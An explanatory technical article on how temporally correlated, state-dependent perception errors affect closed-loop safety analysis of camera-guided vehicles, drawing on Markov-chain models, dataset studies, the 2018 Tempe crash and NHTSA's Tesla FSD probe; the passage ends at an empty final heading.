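# Temporally correlated and state-dependent perception errors in closed-loop analysis

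## Perception errors inside a control loop

A camera-guided car, drone or taxiing aircraft repeats one cycle many times a second. A camera records an image, a neural network uses the image to estimate something the vehicle needs, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a controller chooses an action based on that estimate. The action moves the vehicle, which changes the next image. This cycle is a closed loop. A perception error is an estimate that differs from the true value. In a closed loop, an error can affect later estimates, because a wrong estimate leads to a wrong action, which takes the vehicle to a place where the next image may be harder or easier to interpret.

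Closed-loop analysis tries to establish, before the vehicle is deployed, how often this cycle ends in a crash, or whether it can. It needs a description of the errors, which is hard to write for two reasons. The errors are state-dependent, meaning that their probability or size varies with quantities such as distance and viewing angle. They are also temporally correlated, meaning that an error now makes an error a tenth of a second later more likely. Many published analyses model the dependence on state but leave out much of the correlation in time.

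### The loop as equations

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the loop in four lines, one for each stage at time step *t*:

```
image        o_t     = g(s_t, e_t)
estimate     ŝ_t     = h(o_t)
action       u_t     = π(ŝ_t)
next state   s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)
```

Here s_t is the state, the few variables that the analysis tracks, such as the distance and speed of a car approaching an obstacle. The environment, e_t, contains everything else that affects the image, such as the height of the sun, rain, and the paint on the obstacle. The function g models the camera, h is the neural network, π is the control policy, and f models the physics. All four functions are deterministic. All the randomness in the system enters through e_t, so an assumption about e_t is in effect an assumption about the errors.

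A frame is one sensor reading, usually an image, together with the perception output for it. In braking problems, the output can be a single bit. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an output z_t that equals 1 when the detector reports an obstacle and 0 when it does not. When an obstacle is present, the frame is a hit if z_t = 1 and a miss if z_t = 0.

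### A braking example

A car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its detector has a range of 40 m, and its camera takes 10 frames a second, so the car covers 2 m between frames. Under full braking at 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop. This deceleration is close to the maximum of 7.93 m/s² in the emergency-braking benchmark in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). The controller brakes fully from the first detection, whatever the detector reports afterwards.

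Each miss before the first hit shortens the remaining distance by 2 m. If the first seven frames are misses and the eighth is a hit, the car has 26 m left and stops with 1 m to spare. If the eighth is also a miss, the car has at most 24 m left at the first hit, which is 1 m less than it needs. The car therefore crashes exactly when the first eight frames are all misses, and later frames then affect only the speed of the impact.

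This case is deliberately simple. Cleaveland and colleagues simulated a more detailed one, also at 20 m/s but starting 50 m from the obstacle. Their controller chooses between light and full braking, and does not brake in a frame without a detection. With the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, 330 of 500 runs ended in a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also describes a scenario with consecutive misses, in which a car has stopped ahead. The tracker, the software that carries detected objects over from one frame to the next, drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

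### Miss rate, bursts and persistence

A perception network is usually graded by its per-frame error rate, the fraction of labelled images it gets wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives error counts for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. With headings sorted into three classes, the network chose the wrong class for 3,333 of 11,108 images, or 30%. The error rates for the three true classes were 32.5%, 4.3% and 48.4%. A table of such counts, called a confusion matrix, shows how error depends on the true state, but it doesn't record the order in which errors occurred.

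The order matters because harm usually takes several errors in a row. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build a template for arguing that a perception component is safe, and they run into exactly this gap: hazards arise from sequences of misperceptions, while component tests score single frames. Something has to convert one into the other. Two short drives show how much room there is in between, with a dot for a hit and an X for a miss:

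```
A   . . X X X X X . . . . . . X . . . . . .
B   . X . . . X . . X X . . . X . . . X . .
```

The miss rate is the long-run fraction of frames that are misses, regardless of their order. Both drives contain 6 misses in 20 frames, so the estimated miss rate is 30% for each. A burst is an unbroken run of misses (or, more generally, of frames with errors). Drive A has one burst of five frames and one of a single frame, while drive B has five bursts, none longer than two frames. Persistence is the probability that a miss is followed by another miss. This happens after 4 of the 6 misses in A (67%) and 1 of the 6 in B (17%). Twenty frames are far too few to estimate either number reliably, but the calculation is the same for a long recording. If each frame were an independent draw with a fixed miss probability, persistence would equal the miss rate, here 30%.

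Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to vary detection frequency and the length of detection gaps separately. Their car followed another vehicle to a red light while an artificial error model deleted that vehicle from the perceived scene for intervals of varying length. The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency up to about 75%, then levelled off. Gap length had a much larger effect, and even a car with a low detection frequency could avoid a collision if the gaps were short. Because the errors were artificial, the results don't show how often real detectors produce long gaps.

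### Markov chains and the independence assumption

A Markov chain consists of a set of states, a starting state and a table of transition probabilities, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Piazzoni and colleagues generated their misses with a two-state chain of hits and misses. If q is the persistence, the probability that a miss follows another miss, and r is the probability that a miss follows a hit, then the long-run miss rate is r / (r + 1 − q) and the average burst of misses lasts 1 / (1 − q) frames. With q = 0.8 and r = 0.05, the miss rate is 20% and bursts average five frames. With q = r = 0.2, the miss rate is also 20%, but bursts average only 1.25 frames.

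In closed-loop verification, a chain's state usually describes the vehicle, sometimes together with the current estimate, but has no separate variable for the previous frame's error. Păsăreanu and colleagues replace both the camera and the network with a confusion matrix. At each step, their model draws an estimated heading class using the probabilities measured for the true class. Cleaveland and colleagues similarly give each state a detection probability, but they put an interval around it because the data are finite.

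This is where the independence assumption enters. It holds that, given the modelled state, earlier errors carry no information about the next one:

```
P(z_t = 0 | s_t, s_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, s_{t−2}, z_{t−2}, …) = P(z_t = 0 | s_t)
```

The assumption allows the miss probability to be 60% at one distance and 5% at another, and it allows misses to cluster as a result. It rules out any other way that one frame's error could be informative about the next. In the braking example, with or without the assumption, the crash probability is the probability of a miss in the first frame, times the probability of a miss in the second given a miss in the first, and so on through the eighth. The assumption replaces each conditional probability with the miss probability at the current distance. Per-frame testing can measure that probability, which probably explains much of the assumption's popularity.

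*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) represents perception errors as a probability distribution that depends on the current state. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error* (2022) uses the same structure for a braking system in which perception is the only source of randomness. Motro and Ghosh write in *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) that the standard object-tracking model treats detection as independent from one time step to the next, which they call unrealistic for complex detectors with frequent updates.

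In the loop equations the whole matter comes down to a subscript. Peper and colleagues draw a new environment value e_t at each step. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the loop (with h now covering camera and network together, and g the controller) as

```
x_{t+1} = f(x_t, g(h(x_t, e)))
```

with a single e, such as a level of fog, for the entire run. For a drive of a few seconds the constant e is surely the better description of fog, and the changing e_t the better description of sensor noise. Real images contain both.

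Whether choosing e_t anew at every step invalidates the result depends on the kind of analysis. Akinwande and colleagues let the sun's altitude take any value in its range at every step, even though it stayed constant within each run of their training data. This is safe because they seek a proof that covers every possible sequence of altitudes, including the constant ones. The extra freedom can only make the proof harder to obtain. In a probabilistic analysis, however, drawing the lighting independently in each frame treats eight consecutive frames of glare as eight independent events, and so underestimates how likely they are to occur together.

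### Why errors cluster

A trained detector is normally a fixed function, so identical images produce identical errors. Motro and Ghosh therefore argue that its failures should repeat when inputs are very similar, as successive images usually are at ten frames a second. This similarity has three causes, which need to be treated differently.

**The modelled state changes slowly.** A distant object fills fewer pixels and returns fewer points to a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In one case study, Cleaveland and colleagues use an artificial detector whose detection probability rises smoothly as the object gets closer, from 18% at 50 m to 50% at 35 m and 82% at 20 m. Each frame's detection is drawn independently, with a probability that depends on the distance. Misses still cluster, because a car at 50 m is at 48 m one frame later, where detection is hardly more likely.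 An analyst who pooled all distances into one miss rate would find strong correlation in time. Sorting the frames into distance bands removes this correlation, except for what remains within each band. A model indexed by state therefore fully captures this kind of clustering if the bands are narrow enough.

Hidden conditions that cause perception errors can persist. Low sun may blind a camera for many frames, and a dark car may return too little light to a lidar for as long as it is in view. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that the list of objects that perception passes on often omits properties such as colour and material, because the driving software has no direct use for them. These properties can still determine whether an object is listed at all.

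Suppose that, at a given distance, a detector misses light-coloured cars in 10% of frames and dark ones in 90%, and that the two are equally common. A model that depends only on distance gives a miss probability of 50%. But after a single miss, the car ahead is dark with probability 0.9, so the probability of another miss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. More test data of the same kind or narrower distance bands will not fix the model, because the measured miss rate at that distance will still converge on 50%. The model needs a variable for colour, and the misses in this example are independent once colour is included.

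Grouping perception errors under a label such as "rain" or "reflective" makes them independent across frames only if whatever the label leaves unexplained varies from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues consider a car waiting to turn left that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle in frame after frame. If precipitation is the cause, they treat the errors as independent once the analysis is restricted to precipitation. If the oncoming car's reflective surface is the cause, the errors stay dependent even within the category of reflectance problems, because the same surface is present in every frame. Precipitation presumably differs because the raindrops in front of the lens change between frames.

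Another way to enlarge the model is to treat sensor errors as part of the environment, as *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) does. It draws the errors once, for all the positions a robot might occupy, so errors at neighbouring positions can be as strongly correlated as the data suggest. This doesn't cover errors that change over time at the same position. To handle those, the paper suggests enlarging the state to include the time step.

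**The pipeline has memory.** The equation ŝ_t = h(o_t) makes the estimate a function of the current image alone. With a tracker in the pipeline, the estimate also depends on a stored record m_t:

```
ŝ_t     = h(o_t, m_t)
m_{t+1} = k(o_t, m_t)
```

Two cars using the tracker from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* can receive the same image at the same distance from the same obstacle and still get different tracking results. If one tracker has just recorded eight consecutive misses and the other none, a miss in the current frame makes the first drop the obstacle while the second keeps it. A count of consecutive misses distinguishes the two cases, whereas distance and speed do not. A tracker's memory can cause errors even when detection is perfect. In another experiment by Piazzoni and colleagues, the detector found a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker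 sometimes failed to connect the new detection with the old one. As the probability of such a failure approached one half, the system could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity, and the car did not brake.

A counter is easy to add and keeps track of earlier results, but by itself it doesn't make the probability of the next result depend on them. The taxiing model of Păsăreanu and colleagues uses one to count consecutive rejections by a run-time check on camera images. After each rejection the system takes another picture, and after a set number in a row it aborts. The check rejected 17.9% of the test images, and the model applies that probability independently to every new picture, so three rejections in a row have a probability of about 0.6%. But Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest that a string of rejections could indicate a serious sensor failure or bad weather, either of which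 would still be present for the next picture.

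## Evidence that perception failures persist and depend on conditions

### Errors that last for seconds

Researchers can measure how long perception errors last by replaying recorded traffic through a detector and comparing its output with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) did this for three perception pipelines on the public datasets nuScenes, which has two annotated frames per second (2 Hz), and Argoverse 2, which has ten.

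On nuScenes, a pipeline built around the tracker AB3DMOT reported an object 20 to 25 m ahead for 19 seconds, or 39 annotated frames, although nothing was there. On Argoverse 2, the lidar-and-camera detector BEVFusion missed a real vehicle almost directly in the car's path for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames. BEVFusion also missed a lead car in its own lane on nuScenes for 38 frames. In the braking example, an error lasting eight frames, or 0.8 seconds, is enough to cause a crash.

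Kaul and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their metrics, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. The cars in the recordings also never acted on the errors. A car that had braked for the false object would have recorded different images from then on.

One metric for false objects multiplies an error's duration by the average braking it would require. A false object that lasted 24 frames (12 s) and required gentle braking at 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s of unnecessary slowing. Another required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only three frames, and scored 9.5 m/s. Duration can also reverse the ranking of two systems. On nuScenes, the detector CenterPoint produced more false cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but AB3DMOT's lasted longer and added up to about 50% more unnecessary slowing. Most false and missed objects would have had little effect on the driving. About 90% of the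 missed cars on nuScenes that seemed to require hard braking were not in the vehicle's path.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) looked for misses across a whole dataset rather than in selected cases. They ran CenterPoint on 150 nuScenes scenes and checked a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide in front of the car. Of 6,019 frames, 15.25% contained at least one miss. They then trained a small network to predict these frames from the detector's internal activity over roughly the previous two seconds. Its score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen frame with a miss above one without, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead and still 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead.

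The misses cluster in time, though the scores are modest. If every frame were an independent draw with the same miss probability, activity from 2.5 seconds earlier would not help predict misses, and the score would be 0.5. The cause of the clustering is less clear. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that persistent errors, in which the same object stays missed, may contribute. But their label records only that something in the corridor was missed, and a street that stays crowded for several seconds offers many chances to miss something. A model with enough detail about the scene might account for part of the effect without any memory of earlier errors.

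A detector can miss a person for their entire trajectory. *Tracking the Trackers* (Leal-Taixé, Milan and colleagues, 2017) analysed almost 50 pedestrian trackers on a public benchmark that supplied every tracker with the same detections. As many as 18% of the pedestrians' trajectories contained no detections, and discarding the least confident 10% of detections raised that figure to 55%. No tracker can recover these people, because it has no detections to work from. The trackers also handled partial gaps poorly. Most barely reduced the number of misses, and many increased it by 20% to 30%.

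In the benchmark's 2016 release, annotators marked each pedestrian in 229 frames on average. Even with a miss rate of 90%, if misses were independent, a trajectory of that length would have no detections only about three times in a hundred billion. The detectors were weak by present standards, and the annotators marked people who were fully hidden, which surely explains many of the empty trajectories. The empty trajectories are therefore strong evidence against a single miss rate for all pedestrians, but much weaker evidence against a model that accounts for how visible each person is.

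### Distance, occlusion, light and hardware

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built a model that could in principle help show how much of the clustering disappears after accounting for the object's position and visibility. In their 2020 simulations, they had chosen the numbers in their hit-and-miss chain by hand. This time they estimated them by replaying the nuScenes recordings through the perception module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

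One model of perception errors divided the car's surroundings into 30-degree sectors and 10 m rings, and sorted objects into four visibility levels, from mostly hidden to almost fully visible. Each combination of zone and visibility had its own two-state chain, with its own persistence and its own probability that a miss follows a hit. Where a zone had few examples, the estimate relied on the neighbouring zones.

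Detection became less likely with distance and generally more likely with visibility, and a forward camera detected objects only within its field of view. Straight ahead, the camera's detection rate fell more slowly with distance than the lidar's. The model has no variable for light or object colour, so any effect they have is included in the persistence of each zone.

A simulated car using the fitted models also drove each scenario 500 times. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car with camera-only perception hit the pedestrian or came within 1 m of them in 99.2% of runs. With lidar, or with all sensors combined, it never did. Detection rates were similar in all three cases, but the camera-only car's position errors were so large that it didn't predict the collision.

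Researchers have studied the effects of weather and light more in simulation than in recorded data. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, simulates a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph under 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and occlusion. Five detectors processed the images. To pass, their average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 m, and then stay above that level. Vassilev and colleagues required it to stay there because a sudden drop could make the car stop braking partway.

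Fog and low light reduced detection confidence the most, occlusion delayed recognition of the sign, and all of these effects grew with distance. A few drives with a real vehicle suggested the same pattern. The detectors had only general-purpose training, so their confidence levels probably don't apply to a production car, but the dependence on light and fog is more likely to apply. Light and fog are hidden conditions for a model that tracks only distance.

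Hardware faults inside the computer can also cause persistent errors. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) simulated a memory bit stuck permanently at 1 while the detector YOLOv3 processed 126 frames of road video at 30 frames a second. They called an error persistent if it affected roughly the same part of the image in at least 10 of 15 frames (half a second of video). About 1.8% of the faults in the network's intermediate values, and 3% of those in its stored weights, created persistent false objects. In one example, the false objects lasted for the whole sequence. These faults don't depend on distance, weather or anything else outside the car, so a description of the scene would not reveal them.

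### Three ways to measure persistence

The simplest measure is persistence, the fraction of misses that are followed by another miss in the next frame, which requires only counting. A persistence above the overall miss rate suggests that misses cluster. Closed-loop models assume that errors are independent given the modelled state, so testing this assumption requires comparing frames with the same modelled state. For example, if a detector misses 40% of cars at 30 m, the test is whether it misses more than 40% of the cars at 30 m that it also missed in the previous frame.

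A run-length histogram shows how many bursts of misses lasted one frame, two frames and so on. With independent draws and a miss rate of 30%, fewer than 1% of bursts would reach five frames, because that takes four more misses after the first (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). The histogram is more informative than an average. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) gives the timing errors of a system that recognises road works in video. The system's advisory state began 81 frames (2.7 s) too early or too late on average, but the median error was only 39 frames (1.3 s). The average was higher because of a few very long errors, which matter most for safety.

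Some researchers also record the longest run of misses. *Following the Flow* (2026), on detecting small moving objects with event cameras (sensors that register changes in brightness), reports it for each target, along with the average length of unbroken detection. The longest run is close to the figure needed for a braking analysis, but it grows with the length of the recording, so it can be compared fairly only between detectors tested on the same recordings.

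The third measure, autocorrelation, extends persistence to longer gaps. For a miss rate *p* and a gap of *k* frames, it is

```
ρ(k) = [ P(miss at t+k | miss at t) − p ] / (1 − p)
```

The autocorrelation of misses at a lag of *k* frames is 0 when a miss doesn't change the probability of another miss *k* frames later, and 1 when it guarantees one. For the two-state chain from the previous section, with a persistence of 80% and a miss rate of 20%, the autocorrelation falls quickly, from 0.75 after one frame to 0.24 after five and 0.06 after ten.

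For a detector that misses dark cars in 90% of frames and light cars in 10%, the autocorrelation after one frame is 0.64, a little lower than the chain's. It is still 0.64 after ten or a hundred frames if the same car remains in view, because the car's colour does not change. The two detectors look alike if only persistence is measured, but the autocorrelation at longer gaps distinguishes them and can therefore point to a condition that nobody has thought to record.

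Video researchers more often measure flicker, meaning output that changes from frame to frame when the scene does not. *DetAny4D* (2025) presents a video detector that reduces the frame-to-frame variance of 3D boxes by 10% to 30% compared with leading single-frame detectors. Less flicker does not necessarily mean less persistent error, since a box that sits 2 m too far to the left in every frame doesn't flicker.

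### What can distort the measurements

**Sparse annotation.** Annotating at 2 Hz leaves the detector's output between labeled frames unchecked. Suppose a camera runs at 10 frames a second and its misses follow the two-state chain above, with bursts averaging five frames (0.5 s). If annotators label only every fifth frame, the measured miss rate is still 20%, but the measured persistence drops from 80% to 39%. About a third of the bursts fall entirely between labels and go unrecorded. The rest appear to last 0.8 s on average, longer than the true average of 0.5 s, because two bursts separated by a brief recovery can look like one.

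Kaul and colleagues found far more short-lived false objects in their data when annotating at 10 Hz than at 2 Hz. Their 19-second false object is strictly a series of 39 snapshots taken half a second apart. The annotation rate also limits how a fitted model can be used. The Apollo chains describe half-second steps, so running them unchanged in a simulation at ten steps a second would make the bursts far too short.

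A reported box counts as a detection only if it lies within a chosen distance of the real object. The limit was 2 m for Kaul and colleagues, 3 m for Yatbaz and colleagues, and 10 m for the Apollo model. Kaul and colleagues point out that their rule counts an object reported 2.1 m from its true position as a miss, although a real car might cope with that error. A detector with a constant offset of 2.1 m would therefore have one endless burst of misses under the 2 m rule and no misses under the 3 m rule. If the offset fluctuates around the limit, the rule splits one lasting error into many short bursts. The 16-second miss in Kaul and colleagues' data means that no box matched the vehicle for that long, but the system may still have reported the vehicle at a position outside the limit.

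**The end of a clip can cut an error burst short.** A nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds, so the false object that AB3DMOT reported for 19 seconds filled almost the whole scene and might have lasted much longer in a longer recording. The way unfinished bursts are counted can change the average length. For example, if one burst lasts two frames, another lasts three, and a third has reached 15 when the clip ends, the average is 2.5 frames without the unfinished burst and 6.7 if it is treated as finished.

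Counting transitions avoids both mistakes. The three bursts contain 19 misses with a known next frame, and 17 of those next frames are also misses. That gives a persistence of 89% and an average burst of 9.5 frames. The calculation assumes that persistence does not depend on how long a burst has lasted. That assumption fails when a hidden condition affects the misses, and the third burst can then only be recorded as "at least 15 frames".

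When a camera moves, the same pixel shows a different part of the scene in the next frame, so its label may correctly change. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measures these changes in drone video in which a network labels every pixel. For one network, 30.25% of pixels changed label between sampled frames, averaged over five scenes. Correcting for the drone's movement reduced this only to 26.24%, so most of the changes came from the network giving the same part of the scene a different label.

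A tracker also changes run lengths. It can bridge a gap by predicting where the object has gone, or it can make the gap longer. If a tracker deletes an object after one missed frame and then requires several detections before reporting it again, a one-frame miss at the detector becomes a gap of several frames at the output. *Albireo* (2026), a system for video detection on small devices, was designed to prevent this lengthening. Anyone who uses a published run length needs to know whether it was measured before or after the tracker.

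### The Tempe crash

A system can detect a person continuously and still be wrong about them for seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the automated driving system had recorded. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car at about 44 mph, and tracked her until the crash. A count of misses from then on would be zero. What kept changing was the type of object it took her for:

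| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left of the car |

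The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal of objects of its class. Whenever the woman's classification changed, the system stopped using her previous positions and treated her as a new object with no known movement, so it predicted that she would stay still. If the classification held long enough for a history to build up, the system assumed that she was a vehicle or a cyclist travelling along the lane with the traffic. Neither prediction included her crossing the road. Unknown objects had no typical goal, so the system treated them as static wherever they were.

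The changing label therefore produced a persistent path error. From 5.6 to 2.5 seconds before impact, every one of these predictions placed the pedestrian outside the car's path. An error model that drew a new class for each frame, and a path from that class alone, could not reproduce this failure because it would have no history to lose.

The path errors were one cause among several. The system detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it was designed not to use emergency braking when this could only reduce the severity of a crash, not prevent it. It relied on the human operator to take over, and she had been looking down, away from the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

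### Official findings on glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras alone. The agency was responding to four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. It had listed nine crashes by the time it closed this first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026.

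NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, the agency found more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The two errors have the same cause. FSD may not recognise that the glare or dust hiding the car ahead is impairing its view, and then neither the software nor the driver has a reason to slow down.

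The nine crashes alone aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, which would require the distance driven in glare and fog and a complete list of crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it has not reached a final conclusion about a defect. Tesla's own analysis was that an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

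The agency has since moved to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026), which cites Reuters. In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026). Several ask how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver. During the first interval, a hidden condition can cause one miss after another while the car keeps driving as if its view were clear.

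## How the independence assumption changes the computed failure probability

In the braking example, the car crashes if its detector misses the obstacle in each of the first eight frames. If the detector has a 10% miss rate at every distance, the crash probability depends only on how the misses are arranged in time.

### Eight misses in a row

If misses are independent, the probability of eight in a row is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million.

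Now suppose that the misses follow a two-state chain of hits and misses with a persistence of 0.8, meaning that a miss is followed by another miss with probability 0.8. To keep the miss rate at 10%, the probability *r* of a miss after a hit must satisfy r / (r + 0.2) = 0.1, which gives r = 0.0222. The first frame is a miss with probability 0.1, so the probability of eight misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.8⁷ = 0.021, or about one approach in 48. Under independence, each of the last seven factors would be 0.1 instead of 0.8, so the correlation makes a crash 8⁷, or about two million, times as likely.

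A detector without memory can do even worse. Suppose 10% of approaches are in glare, and the detector misses 91% of frames in glare and 1% otherwise. The overall miss rate is still 10%, because 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1. Within each approach the misses are independent, so the crash probability is 0.1 × 0.91⁸ + 0.9 × 0.01⁸, or about 4.7%.

For a miss rate *p* and a run of *k* frames, the general formulas are

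```
independent misses       p^k
two-state chain          p · q^(k−1)
mixture of conditions    w_1 · m_1^k + w_2 · m_2^k + …
```

where *q* is the persistence, w_i is the share of approaches in condition *i*, and m_i is the miss probability in that condition.

| Misses in a row | Independent | Chain | Glare in 10% of approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
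| 8 | 0.000001% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 10⁻¹⁴ % | 0.35% | 2.2% |

The chain and the glare detector are almost indistinguishable over two frames, because the glare detector's persistence, averaged over all approaches, is 0.83. Over longer runs, they differ more. Putting that measured persistence into the chain formula gives 2.7% for eight misses and 0.6% for sixteen, while the true figures are 4.7% and 2.2%. These estimates are still far more accurate than those that assume independence.

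Practically all of the glare detector's crashes happen in glare, so two improvements that lower the overall miss rate equally can have different effects on the crash probability. Eliminating the remaining misses outside glare would lower the overall miss rate from 10% to 9.1% and leave the crash probability at 4.7%. Reducing the miss probability in glare from 91% to 82% would also lower the overall miss rate to 9.1%, but the crash probability would fall to 2.0%.

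### Why mixing conditions raises the risk

The glare result generalizes. Let *M* be the miss probability in a randomly chosen approach, so *M* is 0.91 in glare and 0.01 otherwise. Its average E[M] is the miss rate *p*. Within one approach, the probability of *k* misses in a row is M^k, so over all approaches it is the average of M^k. Assuming independence amounts to averaging *M* first and then raising that average to the power *k*, which gives p^k.

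Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the resulting error. It applies to convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards, so that a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below it. For such a function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. Since x^k is convex between 0 and 1 for every k ≥ 1,

```
E[M^k] ≥ (E[M])^k = p^k
```

The two sides are equal only if k = 1 or if *M* is the same in every approach. For two frames, the difference equals the variance of *M*. In the glare example, the variance is 0.0729, and adding p² = 0.01 gives the 8.3% in the table. So if an analysis has averaged over a hidden condition of this kind, the true probability of a run of misses is at least as high as the computed one.

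The argument also works when the miss probability changes with distance, as long as a condition that raises it at one distance doesn't lower it at another. Otherwise, the true risk can be lower than the independence assumption implies. Suppose fog makes a detector miss distant obstacles 90% of the time and near ones 10%. In a second, equally common condition, the obstacle is so low that it drops out of the camera's view at close range, and the percentages are reversed. The average miss rate is 50% at both distances, so independence gives a 25% chance of missing the obstacle at both. The true chance is 9% in either condition. Glare and dark paint probably don't behave like this, since they make detection harder at most distances.

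### What remains without the assumption

Even if an analyst knows nothing about how errors depend on one another, the probability of missing an obstacle in all eight frames cannot exceed the probability of missing it in any particular frame. With a 10% miss rate per frame, the crash probability is therefore at most 10%. It reaches 10% if a detector that misses the obstacle in the first frame always misses it in the other seven too.

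Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, base a safety argument on this bound. Their simplified car brakes automatically for stationary objects. Its perception system processes each frame separately, but they point out that the sensor data in successive frames are "certainly not independent". The car must have fewer than one collision per 100,000 km and meets fewer than one object per 100 km, so it may hit at most one object in 1,000. To guarantee this however the misses are correlated, the detector must miss fewer than one object in 1,000 in at least one frame, and they choose the closest frame. If the car had eight chances to detect each object and the misses were independent, a detector that missed the object in 42% of frames would meet the same requirement.

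Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume independence only to show that a system is unsafe. They expect an error in one frame to make the same error more likely in the next, so independence is the best case a developer can hope for. A detector that misses an object in half of all frames would, with eight independent chances, miss one object in 256 every time. At one object per 100 km, that is a collision every 25,600 km, about four times as often as the target allows, and clustered misses would make collisions more frequent. A system that meets the target under independence is not thereby shown to be safe, because clustered misses could still push its collision rate above the target.

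In theory, errors could also be arranged more favourably than at random. Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe the best case in a footnote: no approach contains more than one correct detection, so no detection is wasted. If each approach lasts eight frames, a detector that misses seven frames in eight could then detect every obstacle once, while independent misses at the same rate would cause a crash in 34% of approaches. Similarity between successive images makes the arrangement less favourable than random.

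### What a faster camera is worth

The independence assumption also makes additional frames look more valuable than they are. Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi (2023), in *How Does Perception Affect Safety*, explicitly assume independent frames in a safety metric for a robot arm that works next to a person. The arm slows down once a detector has found the person's hand. If the two are on a collision course, their probability of collision is

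```
(1 − recall)^m
```

where recall is the fraction of objects that the detector finds, and *m* is the number of frames it can process before the arm has used up its safe travel distance. A faster detector processes more frames in that distance, so *m* rises and the computed probability falls exponentially.

Zhang and colleagues made a detector faster by running it only on the part of the image where earlier frames suggested the hand would be. This reduced the total time per frame by up to 26.5%, and the computed average collision probability for one baseline detector fell by 13.5%. The time saving was measured, but the computed safety gain assumes that each additional frame is an independent chance to detect the hand. Choosing the image region from earlier results may even add dependence between frames, because a wrong region in one frame can cause the detector to miss the hand in the next.

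In the braking example, doubling the camera's rate from ten to 20 frames a second would give the car 16 chances to detect the obstacle in time. With independent misses at 10%, the crash probability would fall from one in 100 million to one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). But if something in the scene causes bursts of misses that last half a second on average, they last that long at any frame rate. At 20 frames a second, the average burst is ten frames, so the persistence is 0.9 and the crash probability is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁵, or 2.06%, compared with 2.10% at ten frames a second.

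A continuous-time model avoids this problem because it specifies burst durations in seconds. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models missed detections this way.

### When clustering lowers the risk

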